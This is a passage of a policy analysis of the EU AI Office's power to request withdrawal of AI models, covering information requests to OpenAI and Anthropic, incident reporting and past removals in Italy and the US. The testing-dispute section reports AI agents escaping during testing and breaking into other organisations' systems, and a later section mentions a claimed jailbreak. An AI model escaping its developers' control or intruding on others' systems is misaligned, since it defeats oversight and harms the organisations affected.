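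The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

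Accounts differ on who received the August requests. Virkkunen said that some providers had not been sent one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, although the Commission was not naming recipients at the time.

In an October interview, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said several Chinese companies had received them too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked the two for more detail on how many incidents had happened,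 where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine. The Commission can request a withdrawal without them, and opening them would not show that it planned one.

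Article 55 requires companies like OpenAI to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and failing to do so is one possible ground for a fine. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had reported one incident that came to light in September but not another. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before this duty applies. Even if OpenAI broke the rule, a missing report alone would hardly justify removing a model from the market.

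### How a statement of law became a threat

Regnier made the remark about recalls at the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September. According to Cornelißen, who quotes the news agency AFP, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Asked whether the AI Act offered a way to achieve this, Regnier listed the Commission's powers and said that removing models was for "extreme cases".

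That is a fair summary of Article 93. In the remarks Cornelißen quotes, Regnier did not name a model or announce a procedure. The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

Cornelißen's article ran under the headline "EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf" ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). The headline presented what the law allows as something the Commission might be about to do, and it omitted the qualification about "extreme cases". The article itself was more careful, calling a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. In Costa Rica, El Financiero's *La Comisión Europea exige a los proveedores de IA mayor control*, apparently about the same remarks, presented them as a demand for more control.

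"Warns" would have been more accurate than "threatens", though "threatens" is not baseless, since the official told companies to put things right and then listed the penalties. Four days earlier, the headline of The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) had also overstated what the article reported. In it, Regnier confirmed only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, was in close contact with the company and was monitoring the situation. Three months later the Commission still described its work as requests for information.

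### The dispute over testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the provider places the model on the market. Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents, since they happened during testing.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), quoting from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), gives both positions on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model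 escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording favours Scannell on the escaped model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The official's test, an effect on the EU market, does not appear in the exclusion. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but Article 3 defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

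The Commission has better arguments than the virus comparison. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 offers some support, because it exempts a provider's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Breaking into other organisations' systems could well affect those rights.

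Another argument is that Article 55 already applies to the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU, and an escape during testing may be evidence that a company manages those models' risks badly, even if the Act does not cover the test itself. OpenAI's position would also be weaker if one of the models involved was already on the EU market. According to The Next Web, the models involved included Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

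This dispute matters more for a fine than for a withdrawal, because OpenAI cannot withdraw a model it never put on the market. To request a withdrawal because of these incidents, the Commission would have to show that a model on sale in the EU poses a similar danger, or that OpenAI's safeguards are too poor for it to keep selling its models.

### Staff and tariffs

The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. At the end of July, its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen had earlier given Parliament a slightly higher figure of over 40 for the AI safety unit, and more than 140 for the whole Office, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office is growing, but in May five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's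 resources did not match its tasks.

A few lawyers could draft a request for withdrawal, but defending it in court would take far more people. The Commission would need technical evidence that milder measures were not enough, and the companies know their models better than anyone else. The Office can bring in outside experts, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lack of staff is therefore more likely to delay a withdrawal than to prevent one.

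Trade is the other constraint. In 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies, and the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to make such laws (Euronews, 2025). Trump threatened tariffs again in July 2026, after the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, its competition rules for the largest platforms, according to The Next Web.

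The earlier threat did not prevent that fine. But a withdrawal would be a bigger step than a fine, because it would disrupt European businesses as well as the American provider, and Europe has no leading model of its own. There is no public evidence that the Commission has held back a measure under the AI Act because of tariffs. The politics may also be changing. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

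### A power that works without being used

Some supporters of the Act would say that the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of its effect, because a company that knows it could lose access to the EU market has a reason to cooperate long before anyone makes a formal request. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to be ready to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

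There is some evidence for this view. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company agreed in June, two months before the Commission's powers began. The approaching date may have helped, but Anthropic was also giving access to other organisations at the time. The replies to the formal requests are better evidence, since the documents the two companies had volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. But the companies could have replied because they risked a fine for ignoring the requests, even if they did not fear a withdrawal.

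The Commission's leverage also depends on whether companies believe it would act. OpenAI might reasonably doubt that it would remove every GPT model from European offices overnight. It is easier to believe that the Commission would request that OpenAI hold back one new version or disable one risky function in the EU, because that would disrupt Europeans much less.

The Commission's power to request a withdrawal may already influence customers. Cornelißen advises software developers to build products that can switch models with a change of setting, and project managers to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk. A company that follows this advice would suffer less from a withdrawal, which would make it easier for the Commission to request one.

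### What a withdrawal would reach

A withdrawal would cover only the EU market, so OpenAI could go on training and testing the model. A withdrawal would do little to prevent the kind of incident that prompted the debate, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a European company's servers even if the model is not sold in the EU.

Within the EU, a withdrawal would affect many products besides ChatGPT. A hospital's transcription tool, a bank's help desk and a student's study app may all send their requests to the same GPT model. If OpenAI stopped answering requests from the EU, all of them would fail until their makers switched to another model. The replacement may behave differently enough to need new testing.

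The case is less clear when an American company sells an app to Europeans but calls the model from servers in the United States. OpenAI would see an American customer, although the model's users would be in the EU. Article 93 does not specify how far a provider must go to find and stop such use. The Commission would probably have to set this out in its request, for example by asking OpenAI to forbid such use in its contracts.

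Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case because the provider cannot disable existing copies. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled one called Kimi K3. The Next Web reported that developers ranked it above leading American models in a blind comparison of coding ability. If the Commission requested its withdrawal, Moonshot could take down its download page and close its online service to the EU, but people who already had copies could keep sharing them. A national authority could still act against a risky product built on such a copy, but only one product at a time. A withdrawal therefore works best on models like those behind ChatGPT, which run on the provider's servers.

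Models released before August 2025 have a transition period that ends in August 2027. Until then, the Commission can hardly request the withdrawal of such a model because its documentation is missing. To request the withdrawal of a dangerous one, it would have to rely on the wide reading of Article 93. This makes little difference to ChatGPT today, because OpenAI has released newer models since August 2025. It matters more for businesses that still run older models because replacing them is expensive.

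### Two removals under other laws

Authorities have already made AI companies take products offline, though not under the AI Act. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used EU data protection law to order OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, told people too little about this and did not check users' ages. The order did not require anyone to block a website, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing its users' data, so it closed the service there itself.

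In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to change. The company published more information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after it disappeared. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI EUR 15 million. The company challenged the fine in court.

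The American case was broader. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European AI Forum (2026), an industry group, describes a directive to block foreign nationals from using them. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the government ordered both models offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality and had to block everyone. The removal was temporary. Fable 5 featured in the coding comparison that The Next Web reported in late July, and ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September.

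In both cases the company removed the product itself and later brought it back. Neither government needed the ability to shut the product off, because the companies judged that defying the order would be worse for them than obeying it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably decide the same way if they received a request under Article 93, although they might ask a court to suspend it first.

The Italian order affected only one country, while the American one took models away from customers everywhere, including in Europe. The Commission could not order a worldwide withdrawal, since its power ends at the EU's borders. A withdrawal under the AI Act would more likely resemble the Italian case, with OpenAI closing a service in the EU, making the changes the Commission wanted and then reopening it.
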